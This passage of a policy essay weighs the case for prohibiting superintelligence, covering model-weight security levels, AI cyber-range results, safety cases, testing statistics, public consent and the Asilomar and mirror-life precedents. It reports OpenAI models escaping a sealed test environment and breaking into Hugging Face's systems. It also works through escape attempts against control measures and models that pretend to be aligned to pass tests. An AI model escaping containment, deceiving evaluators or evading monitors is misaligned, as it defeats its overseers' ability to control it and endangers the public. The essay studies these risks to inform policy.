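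| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection, chips that protect the weights even from the computer they sit in |

An SL5 attacker is comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. They work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and access that their state has built up over decades.

Under the draft standard, the weights would sit in sealed parts of the network called weight enclaves, which run only code that the developer has tested and signed. A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to prevent theft even if every other protection fails. This works because weights are very large compared with text. At a gigabit per second, a two-terabyte file of weights could be copied out in under five hours. At a megabit per second, it would take about six months, but the same line could still carry more than 100,000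 characters of text a second.

Some of what SL5 needs doesn't exist yet. Thiergart and colleagues find gaps in the protection that today's commercial AI chips offer, and they say nobody can reliably detect material a skilled attacker has planted in training data. They also aren't sure that private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. The task force behind the draft wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

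Even then, the protection would not be certain. RAND's scale describes SL4 as a system that can "likely" thwart most of the relevant attacks. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) defines SL5 only as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. A developer that fully met the highest security standard would therefore still not have disproved Premise 2 of the argument for a prohibition, which is that no known measure *reliably* prevents catastrophe.

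Weights are also easier to protect than the knowledge of how to make them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the scale to research methods, which an employee can give away in a brief conversation or by leaving a screen visible. A rival who learned them would still have to pay for training, but might need much less computing power.

### Where the leading developers stand

Judging by public evidence, the better-protected developers are at around SL3. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's policy of the time, which covered criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The policy did not cover states that invent new attacks for a particular target, though Anthropic expected to need protection from state-level theft later. The *International AI Safety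 Report 2026* found that security varies across the industry. Some developers commit to resisting cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which is RAND's definition of SL3, while others have made no public security commitment.

A company can also commit to a security level without meeting it. According to *Security*, a talk about protecting data centres and model weights, AI companies sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops, though the speaker expected this to become rarer. RAND's SL2 benchmark already rules out keeping weights on laptops.

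According to the International AI Safety Report, there was no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025, but this is only mildly reassuring. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. It also notes that most intrusions by skilled state groups go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said the public never hears about most such attacks.

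Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces won't be enough to fix this, even though companies have strong incentives to protect their intellectual property. One likely reason is that a company loses its investment when someone steals its model, while the public bears most of the harm if the thief uses it for an attack.

### The Zero Energy test

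RAND's experts judged what human attackers could do in 2024, and RAND warned that this might change substantially. Britain's AISI has since measured how well AI models do the same kind of work. In April 2026 a model for the first time completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models have beaten the institute's hardest test.

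Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. It represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped AISI build it, and Britain's cybersecurity agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), helped review the design. The network has three separate parts, for corporate work, management and research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that each model started on a computer that was connected to the network but had no login for it. AISI told the model only that it had to gain administrative control of the research part.

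Constantin (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI's earlier ranges contained a weak path for the models to find, but that Zero Energy did not.

| Model | Completed runs it solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

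The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model succeeded twelve times in a row. It might not always succeed, but a model with a 75% success rate would do this only about 3% of the time. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which no model had done on AISI's earlier ranges. The institute had spent five months building Zero Energy, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to hold "for a lot longer".

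Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. The network had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. AISI had turned off one of Windows' stronger protections because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software had no updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small and had none of the cloud services that most organisations use, so it is hard to say how the models would do against a typical large company.

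AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results are a better guide to what a thief could do with stolen weights. They don't show what a member of the public could get the models to do.

The last problem was a mistake in the settings of the network's router, which let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. That is a good reason to discount the result somewhat. But it also suggests that defending a network is difficult, because specialists spent five months on this one, had it reviewed by a national agency, and still left the mistake in place.

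Results from another outside test were more modest. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges in which the model had to find previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top tier, which Irregular calls Elite.

The models are improving quickly, though. AISI tracks the length of the cybersecurity tasks they can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In a year, the length would grow by a factor of about 2.8 at the earlier rate and almost 6 at the later one.

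The low cost may matter as much as the skill. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per hour, 1,000 copies could work around the clock for a year for about $96 million, less than a tenth of the budget of the attacker that SL5 is meant to withstand. The copies would still be much weaker than that attacker because they couldn't walk into a building and would lack its decades of accumulated access and its secret expertise, though a superintelligence would probably have the expertise.

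### Keeping the model inside

RAND's levels rank human attackers, so meeting SL5 would not by itself show that a developer could contain a superintelligence. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model as an unusual kind of insider. They think defences against hostile states would also provide much of the protection needed against such a model, but their draft has no measures specific to it. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026.

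Some SL5 measures don't get weaker as the model gets smarter. However intelligent a model is, it can't send two terabytes in an afternoon over a line that carries a megabit per second. If containment meant only keeping the weights in one place, physical limits like this might be enough, provided nobody could trick or bribe the people in charge into removing them.

A model's work has to leave the enclave, or there would be no reason to build the model. If the model writes a program, engineers will want to install it, and a program small enough to pass through the slow line in seconds could still do a lot of damage. The same is true of a drug design or advice to a government. Security can control how much comes out, but judging whether it is safe to use requires human oversight. A developer could release only work that people can fully check, but that would give up most of what people want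 a superintelligence for.

### Whether defenders can catch up

AI helps defenders as well. A software company can run the best available model on its code before release and fix the flaws it finds. Once customers install a fix, it protects them from every attacker who hoped to use that flaw. If a program has a limited number of flaws, and the repairs don't introduce many new ones, making flaws easier to find should eventually help defenders more than attackers.

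The figures for 2026 partly support this. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that AI lets people find and fix flaws "faster than ever" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The project that maintains the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand flaws in October alone, and large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update. But as of early November, experts had not seen attackers exploit flaws at a correspondingly higher rate.

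Three weeks later, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had observed a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. The attackers were exploiting only familiar weaknesses, but AI let them do so faster, more cheaply and in more places.

The patch counts and the attacks are compatible, because a patch protects only those who install it. Suppose a company takes 14 days to install each patch. If attackers need 30 days to turn a published patch into a working attack, the company is protected in time. If AI cuts that to two days, the company is exposed for 12 days, even though it installs patches as quickly as before. Patch counts also leave out flaws that have been found but not fixed, so they can't show by themselves that defenders are gaining.

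Martin reported in September that Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, thinks AI favours attackers for now because defenders can't yet use it as freely. Attackers can run an AI agent on a hospital's network without caring whether it crashes something. The hospital's staff have to avoid crashes, so they will want to test a defensive agent carefully before letting it change anything.

Defenders get some warning if they can use the best models first. AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models in cyber ability, and its later tests found smaller gaps. Defenders may therefore have about half a year, or less, to find and fix the vulnerabilities a new model can exploit before a similar open-weight model is available. AISI cautions that open-weight models might take longer to match the leading models' more recent gains.

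Mathematical proofs of security could end this race for some programs, because those programs would contain no flaws of the kind the proofs rule out. The British projects are meant to test whether AI can help write such proofs for production software, but they aren't yet evidence that defenders are catching up. Proofs also wouldn't stop someone from bribing an employee, and a proof about a router's software would not have caught the mistake in Zero Energy unless it also covered the router's settings.

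Defenders of ordinary software seem to be behind attackers, but probably not permanently. Attackers mostly exploit old weaknesses that defenders know how to fix, and the 2026 figures contain no evidence that the supply of flaws is endless. Defenders also seem to be behind in protecting model weights from the most capable states, but catching up there looks slower and less certain because it depends on new chips, special buildings and perhaps government vetting.

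A developer trying to contain its strongest model has no better model to defend with, unlike a company defending itself against criminals, which can use a model as good as theirs and often a better one. The developer has to rely on weaker models or on copies of the one it doesn't trust, and it faces the same problem with each new strongest model. Physical limits reduce this disadvantage but don't remove it, because people still have to decide what to let out.

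If security is only lagging behind, premise 2 is true for now and supports stopping until security catches up. On the task force's timetable, that means waiting until at least 2028, and a prohibition could name SL5 as one of the conditions for lifting it. If the disadvantage in containing the strongest model is permanent, no security standard could be sufficient for lifting the prohibition. Developers would then need alignment or oversight good enough that safety didn't depend on containment.

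## What evidence and whose consent would be enough to proceed

If a developer claims that its alignment methods would keep a superintelligence safe even if it escaped the developer's computers, someone has to decide whether to believe the claim. Under Premise 3, developers can neither find adequate safeguards by trial and error on such a system nor show beforehand that their safeguards work. The Statement on Superintelligence would prohibit development until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly approved. If nobody could ever meet those conditions, this seemingly temporary prohibition would be permanent in practice.

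### Four ways to argue that a system is safe

Safety cases come from industries where failures can kill people. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted them in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and industries from car-making to high-rise building have since followed.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer could make that its AI is safe into four kinds. It compares the AI to a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is a baby who couldn't steal it, is in jail, or could steal it but wouldn't. Failing that, the owner might take the word of the head of a security company that the diamond is safe.

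| Argument | What the developer has to show | Whether it works for a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions | No |
| Control | The system could not cause one under the restrictions in place | Only if testers can match the system's best attack |
| Trustworthiness | The system could cause one but would not | In principle, with methods that nobody has yet |
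| Deference | AI advisers that people have good reason to trust vouch for the system | In principle, if the advisers are trustworthy themselves |

To argue inability, a developer has a team list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe and design harmless tasks that need the same skills. If the system fails those tasks even after training on them, it is probably too weak to be dangerous. This argument is relatively well established. The other three lacked well-established methods when *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) reviewed them. But Clymer and colleagues expect a system that could do half of an economy's cognitive work to have some of the dangerous abilities already. If so, developers would lose their best argument well before reaching superintelligence.

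To support a control argument, testers attack the developer's restrictions on the system and count how often they get through. Suppose that 2% of a system's escape attempts succeed, the developer catches 90%, and the rest fail unnoticed. If the developer shuts everything down the first time it catches an attempt, the chance that a success comes first is 2/(2 + 90), or about 2.2%. That chance would be higher if the system learned from its unnoticed failures. The 2% estimate is also based only on attacks the testers thought of. Testers have advantages, such as knowing how the defences work, but Clymer and colleagues doubt that developers could show these were enough against a system whose planning was as superhuman as its other work.

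Trustworthiness arguments have to show that a system's good behaviour in tests will continue. It might stop if the system meets a rare input, missed in testing, that sets off terrible behaviour, or if its circumstances change, for example because it gets a real chance to seize power. Engineers protect against rare failures by adding backups, such as separate brakes on each wheel of a car. A developer could likewise have several AIs check each other, which works as long as they don't all fail together. To deal with changed circumstances, researchers would like to read a system's beliefs directly and find out whether it expects its actions to do harm. This could work for a system of any ability, but when Clymer and colleagues wrote, nobody had definitively located a belief inside a model.

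Deference has the most obvious appeal in the case of a superintelligence, since people could consult advisers nearly as capable as the system. But it has the same weakness as nested oversight, because each adviser needs another argument that it is trustworthy, and the chain has to start with an argument people can check for themselves.

Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen examples of these arguments on how practical they are, how strong they could be and how far they would extend to more powerful systems, and none got the top rating on all three.

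A safety case can also be wrong. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard, an inquiry found serious flaws in the aircraft's safety case. Clymer and colleagues therefore want an independent team to write an opposing "risk case", so that regulators hear both sides, as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues object that safety engineers designed risk cases to replace safety cases, and that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected them. Whatever the document is called, it seems well worth paying someone to argue against a developer with so much to gain.

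Feakins and colleagues make a more basic criticism, that AI safety cases mostly argue a finished model is safe because testers found nothing wrong with it. The safety case for an airliner is based mainly on engineering decisions made throughout its development, and the fact that test planes don't crash is only a small part of it. They think AI developers should argue in the same way. That would be an improvement, but developers who train their models rather than design them in detail have far fewer design decisions to point to than an aircraft maker does.

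### What testing can show

If a system's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it passes all of *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a tester who sees no failures can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. At that confidence level, showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in a million takes about 3 million.

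Medical researchers use the same rule when a drug trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to such studies, warns that finding no harm does not prove there is none, and that readers should ask how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applied the rule to eight sets of prompts that testers use to provoke harmful answers. The largest had 2,100 prompts, and a model that passed all of them might still give a harmful answer once in about 700 tries. A model that gave a harmful answer once in a thousand tries would get a perfect score on a set of 313 prompts 73% of the time.

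Those figures are for single answers, but people want to know whether a superintelligence will cause a catastrophe at any point while it is running. Suppose it makes a million important decisions a day, and people will accept a 0.1% chance of catastrophe in its first year. The chance that any one decision causes a catastrophe can then be only about 3 in a trillion. Showing this would take about 1.1 trillion trials without a failure, which is 3,000 years of the system's work.

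Software engineers have known about this problem for decades. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered a flight computer that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. Waiting for a single failure would take more than a million years with one computer and 114 years with 10,000. AI developers have an advantage here because models are easy to copy. With a million copies, the same test would take a little over a year.

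So the number of trials may not be the main obstacle. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and both assumptions would probably be false for a superintelligence.

Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a system is only pretending to be aligned and will misbehave once it can win. An aligned system would pass every test, and so would a pretending one, because no test gives it a real chance to win. After 30,000 perfect trials, the evaluators should still think there is a 10% chance that the system is pretending. The trials all depend on whether it is pretending, so together they reveal no more about that than one trial would.

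Better tests would help more than additional ones. If each test had a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing a system that was only pretending to be safe, 3,000 tests without a failure would lower the evaluators' probability that it was pretending from 10% to about 0.6%. But the tests would have to be realistic enough to fool a superintelligence, and safe enough that nobody would be hurt if the system failed one.

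*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that tests of an AI system should include each important kind of input as often as it appears in real use. Nobody knows what mix of situations a superintelligence would meet, partly because it would create many of them itself. Some statistical methods also treat all failures alike. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) presents a way to limit the chance of failures that testing missed, but acknowledges that it cannot deal with failures that are both very rare and very damaging.

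Backup systems raise the problem of independence again. Butler and Finelli imagine three versions of a program that vote on each answer. If each version is wrong once in a million runs, and their mistakes are independent, two will be wrong together only about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment with 27 versions of one program and a million test inputs, versions failed together much more often than this reasoning predicts. Some inputs are harder to handle correctly, so several programmers make mistakes on the same ones. AIs trained on similar data may have even more mistakes in common.

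According to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), if someone starts with no idea how reliable a system is, a year without a failure gives them only even odds of another year without one. The chance of no failures over the next ten years is 1 in 11. A company's record with earlier products doesn't help much. If a method has worked on all of *n* products, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it works on the next is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A developer that had aligned 20 models in a row would still have about a 4.5% chance of failing with the next, assuming the next is no harder to align.

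People always start with some idea of how safe a system is, and a good theory of why it is safe could justify much more confidence than these formulas do. Littlewood and Strigini accept this but insist that the prior belief must have a scientific basis. For a superintelligence, nearly all the confidence would have to come from the theory.

Passengers nevertheless fly every day in airliners whose software nobody has tested for a billion hours. Aviation authorities concluded that they could not measure such low failure rates, so they certify software largely by checking that its makers followed good practice. This has worked well, but new aircraft usually resemble old ones, and investigators learn from each crash. The first superintelligence would have no close predecessor, and if premise 1 is right, a failure might leave no one to investigate it.

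Littlewood and Strigini describe another option, designing the wider system so that its software doesn't have to be so reliable. British guidelines told nuclear operators never to assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needs more safety than that needs separate protection. Developers could similarly keep AI away from anything that could cause a catastrophe. With a superintelligence, though, the separate protection would have to withstand deliberate attempts to get around it, which a faulty reactor doesn't make.

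### How much risk would be acceptable

No test can reveal how small a risk is small enough. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a way to certify AI systems, argues that a public authority has to choose the acceptable failure rate before engineers start measuring. It compares this to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will put up with in order to travel faster. Other industries have made such choices:

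| Activity | Harm | Limit or target |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear reactor | Damage to the core | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| US nuclear reactor | Large early release of radioactivity | 1 in 100,000 per year |
| Airliner | Catastrophic failure of a system | 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| AI, as an example in Clymer and colleagues | Thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage | 1 in 1,000 for the period of use |

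AI researchers' estimates of the risk of catastrophe are far above these limits. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, and the median respondent gave AI a 5% chance of causing human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment.

The 5% and 1 in 100,000 figures can't be compared directly, because the survey covered all future AI and the nuclear figure is for one reactor in one year. If all of the world's 440 or so reactors only just met the American target, the chance of at least one large release somewhere in a century would be about one in three. So people already live with a probability of disaster higher than 5%, but they could recover from that disaster.

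The more people an accident could kill, the lower its acceptable probability. As a rough calculation, suppose a large release kills 10,000 people. With 440 reactors at the target, releases would kill an average of 44 people a year. An event that kills 8 billion people would need a yearly chance of about 1 in 180 million to keep the average that low. If people would take a thousand times more risk for superintelligence than for nuclear power because it might bring much greater benefits, the limit would be 1 in 180,000. A 5% chance spread over a century is about 1 in 2,000 per year, which is about ninety times that limit.

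Someone could reject this calculation by claiming that the benefits would be even greater, and an argument about what a prohibition would give up has to consider that claim. The calculation does show why a limit of 0.1%, which might suit a very large accident, is too loose for extinction. Clymer and colleagues themselves want lower limits for worse outcomes. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) applies the same principle to evidence, which should be stronger when the outcome would be worse, and quotes Yoshua Bengio's demand for "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about".

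### Whether scientists could agree

The Statement's first condition is broad scientific consensus, but experts currently disagree widely. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has put the chance of catastrophe below 0.01%, Geoffrey Hinton has put it at 10 to 20%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks catastrophe is almost certain. Surveyed researchers' answers also depended on the wording. When Grace and colleagues asked specifically about extinction or disempowerment because people cannot control AI, the median was 10%, twice the median for extinction or disempowerment from AI in general. A narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so these numbers are more like expressions of concern than measurements.

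This disagreement matters less than it seems. The survey was about how AI development will turn out, whereas the Statement is about whether scientists agree that a particular plan would be safe. Hinton and LeCun could disagree about the danger of building a superintelligence with today's methods and both be convinced that a new method was safe.

However, they would need grounds for being convinced. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, sort systems by how well people can check claims about them. People can test a simple existing machine directly and a complicated one in part. For a new reactor that exists only on paper, they can rely on earlier reactors and well-established physics. A superintelligence is in the hardest category, with no predecessors and no mature theory. People can't check a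 claim about its safety, or the argument for that claim, against experience, so they have to rely entirely on the quality of the reasoning and on other experts' review of it.

Barrett and colleagues also applied their method to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that building superintelligence would kill everyone. They suspected nobody could answer every serious objection to that argument either. If so, neither side can prove its case, and the outcome depends on which side has the burden of proof.

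Barrett and colleagues recommend developing and deploying systems in the hardest category gradually, so that people gain experience and the systems become easier to assess. This is sensible if the early steps are survivable. Someone who accepts premise 3 would reply that experience from the earlier steps does not cover the one that matters.

Scientists might come to agree if a theory of alignment repeatedly made surprising predictions about weaker systems that proved correct. Clymer and colleagues suggest a test of this kind, in which one team trains AI systems with hidden habits and another tries to predict how they will behave. Barrett and colleagues would also test the decision-makers, for instance by giving them a safety case with planted errors and seeing whether they find them all. These tests wouldn't settle how a superintelligence would behave, but after many successes, refusing to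 believe the theory would start to look unreasonable.

So the condition could perhaps be met, though probably not soon. It would help a great deal if the Statement defined who counts as a scientist and how many have to agree. Requiring everyone to agree would give the single most worried expert a veto. If only people who work on the most advanced models counted, most of the voters would be employees of the companies that wanted to proceed. Soon after the Statement's release, the policy analyst Dean Ball and others criticised it for not explaining how to carry it out, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. The writer Scott Alexander was among those who replied that a statement of shared opinion can encourage people to work out the details. That is a fair defence of a petition, but a law would need the details from the start.

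A consensus can also be weak evidence of safety. Barrett and colleagues warn that AI now produces safety documents that look coherent even when no person really understands them. If a thousand scientists agreed that a superintelligence was safe because they had all read the same AI's analysis, their agreement would be only as reliable as that AI.

### What the polls measure

The Future of Life Institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults along with the Statement. In it, 64% thought that superintelligence should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Hardin reports that 73% wanted robust regulation of AI, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development.

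With 2,000 people, random sampling error is only about two percentage points either way, so the wording is a bigger concern than the sample. The 64% combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would be happy to go ahead once the technology was safe. "Until it is proven safe" is also easy to agree with, because it doesn't mention anything people would have to give up. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said the results showed that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That overstates them, because the 95% would also include people who had no opinion or who wanted to race under light regulation.

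Public support for restricting AI varies with the question asked. In January 2025 YouGov polled more than 2,000 British adults for ControlAI. A law making developers prove that their systems are safe before release had 87% support, while a ban on AI smarter than humans had 60%. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* reports an American poll in which nearly 70% of voters, including 70% of Republicans, considered oversight of AI companies extremely or very important, though voters who want oversight may not want a prohibition.

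These results are good evidence that companies don't have strong public buy-in now, but they are much less useful for deciding what would count as having it. Opinions on a technology that doesn't exist could change quickly if, for instance, a company credibly promised to cure most cancers. A government could seek a vote in the legislature or a referendum instead of relying on polls, but this would still consult only its own citizens about something that would affect the whole world.

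### Why consent might matter even if the system were safe

If the Statement only demands safety, as Stuart Russell suggests, its second condition adds little, since people who were sure that superintelligence was safe would have no good reason to object. Anthony Aguirre, whose institute wrote the Statement, complains instead that nobody building these systems has asked humanity whether doing so is acceptable.

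A surgeon needs a patient's permission even for an operation that is certain to succeed, because the patient has to live with the result. Superintelligence could change what work people do, who governs them and what they can achieve by their own efforts. People could reasonably not want those changes even if nobody was harmed. They also couldn't opt out the way someone can refuse an operation or decide not to own a car.

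There are good reasons not to give every person a veto over developing superintelligence. Nobody held a vote on electricity or the internet, and most people are glad to have both. Requiring public approval for every important invention would have stopped a great deal of progress. A prohibition also affects people who never agreed to it, including patients who might have lived if AI had found a cure in time. These are weaker reasons for letting a few companies decide alone, particularly when the result might be impossible to undo. People could regulate or partly abandon the internet if they turned against it, but it isn't clear that they could do the same with a superintelligence.

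The first condition also depends partly on consent. If only the public can choose how much risk to accept, scientists cannot call a superintelligence "safe" until the public has chosen. They can estimate the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000, but they have no special authority to decide that this is low enough for everyone else.

### Recombinant DNA, from moratorium to routine

Biologists once voluntarily paused dangerous research and later resumed it with good reason. In the early 1970s they learned to cut DNA from one organism and insert it into another, usually the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Some worried that they might accidentally create a bacterium that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone the most worrying experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar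 in California to decide what to do next.

The meeting's participants built something very like a safeguard ladder, with four levels of risk, from minimal to high, and stricter laboratory precautions at each step up. For riskier work, scientists were also to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Some experiments, such as inserting DNA from the most dangerous pathogens or genes for powerful toxins, fell above the top level, and participants wanted these deferred whatever the precautions.

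In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into rules for the research it funded. The rules set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and forbade six kinds of experiment.

The NIH relaxed its 1976 rules on recombinant DNA research over the next six years as evidence came in. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists in infectious disease reviewed the evidence on K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used. After decades in laboratories, it no longer survived well in the human gut, and the specialists concluded that inserting DNA would not make it cause an epidemic. In a maximum-security laboratory, NIH scientists put the DNA of a virus that causes tumours in rodents into K-12 and exposed mice to the bacteria, which were far less infectious than the virus. Many laboratories were also doing the permitted experiments, and nobody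 traced an illness to them. New rules in 1979 moved much of the work to lower levels of containment and let the NIH's director make exceptions to the bans on certain experiments. In 1982 the NIH replaced the remaining bans with case-by-case review.

The public also took part in the decision. When Harvard planned a laboratory for moderately risky experiments in 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked for a pause and appointed a board of local residents, none of whom worked in the field, to study the question. After months of hearings, the board recommended allowing the research with somewhat stricter precautions than the NIH required, and the city made this law in 1977. People without scientific training listened to experts who disagreed and reached a sensible decision, which is encouraging for the Statement's second condition.

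Asilomar shows that a ban on the most dangerous work can coexist with progress on less dangerous work, and that people do lift bans when the evidence is good. But similar evidence would be hard to get for superintelligence. The bacteria could not recognise a test or wait for a better opportunity, as a superintelligence might. Researchers could make the organisms they feared on a small scale in a sealed room, and an accident would probably have made a few people ill before anyone contained it. K-12 also stayed the same strain, so what scientists learned about it in 1977 was still true in 1982, whereas an AI developer's next model is a new system, and findings about the previous one may not apply to it.

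### Mirror life, which scientists decided not to build

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which nobody had yet made. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life on Earth almost always uses the same form of each. Proteins, for example, are built from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. The scientists feared that it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

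"Confronting risks of mirror life" recommended that nobody build mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. Some of the scientists who wrote it had previously worked towards making mirror cells. The paper estimated that such an organism was at least ten years away, so it was proposing to stop long before anyone reached the dangerous stage.

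The scientists' position on mirror life is closer than Asilomar's to what critics of superintelligence want. They put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to proceed, and didn't propose a higher level of containment because a single escape might be irreversible. They didn't try to restrict related work, so chemists can still make individual mirror molecules, some of which might be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Aguirre's distinction between superintelligence and Tool AI is likewise meant to restrict the first while allowing the second.

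The comparison is weaker in other ways. The case against mirror bacteria relies on biology that scientists understand fairly well, while experts still disagree about whether a superintelligence would try to take power. A bacterium that lives and reproduces is easy to tell apart from a single mirror protein, whereas AI systems become more capable by degrees. Few people had much to lose by giving up mirror bacteria, and no company was earning money from a slightly less complete version.

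Scientists can also look for the compelling evidence without building a mirror organism. They can make individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce, and test whether immune cells respond to them. AI researchers can study weaker models, but nobody knows how to isolate the dangerous part of a superintelligence and test it before building the whole system.

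## The case that safeguards can keep pace with capability

People who expect safeguards to keep pace with capability think that if developers ever reach superintelligence, they will do so through a long series of systems, each a little more capable than the last. Developers can study each system while it is still manageable and use what they learn to make the next one safe, so researchers don't need to isolate and test the dangerous part of a superintelligence in advance. On this view, premise 2 of the argument for a prohibition, that no known measure reliably prevents catastrophe, could be true without supporting a ban, because nobody needs safeguards for a superintelligence until they are about to build one.

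### Learning from one system to the next

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes this approach as treating safety as a science. The company doesn't assume that theory can predict every problem, so it practices "iterative deployment," releasing models one after another and learning from what happens. It also looks for safety methods that become more effective as models become more capable. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) traces the strategy to GPT-2, an early text generator that OpenAI was nervous about releasing. Altman writes that the worry was misplaced but taught the company to proceed in stages. Altman also expects periods when companies and governments will have to solve serious safety problems together before going further.

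The argument that AI should not be developed without known safeguards would also have ruled out systems that people now use every day. In 2020 nobody knew how to supervise an AI agent that works alone for hours, and researchers had no such agents to practise on. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, compares slowing down for alignment research then to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, because the models were too weak to deceive or manipulate anyone in an interesting way. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

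Safeguards against misuse have improved quickly. In 2025 Anthropic tested filters called constitutional classifiers, which it had trained on examples written by another AI. The filters cut the success rate of a large set of attempts to trick a Claude model into giving dangerous answers from 86% to 4.4%. Later that year Britain's AISI reported that its experts had needed about 10 minutes to find a general way around one model's protections against biological misuse, but more than 7 hours, roughly forty times as long, for a model released six months later. AISI still got past the protections of every system it tested.

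These filters stop people from misusing a model that isn't trying to defeat them. They are weaker evidence that safeguards would work against a model that is trying to, because that model would also improve with each generation.

Learning from mistakes also requires surviving them, which is the subject of premise 3. Optimists expect serious warnings well before the first irreversible failure. The main warning of 2026 is consistent with this view. During a security test that summer, OpenAI models escaped a sealed environment through a previously unknown flaw, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody was hurt, and OpenAI greatly expanded its monitoring afterwards.

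But a warning is useful only if people have time to act on it. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, no better aligned than those, could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would leave less time to invent and test a new safeguard than most safety research takes.

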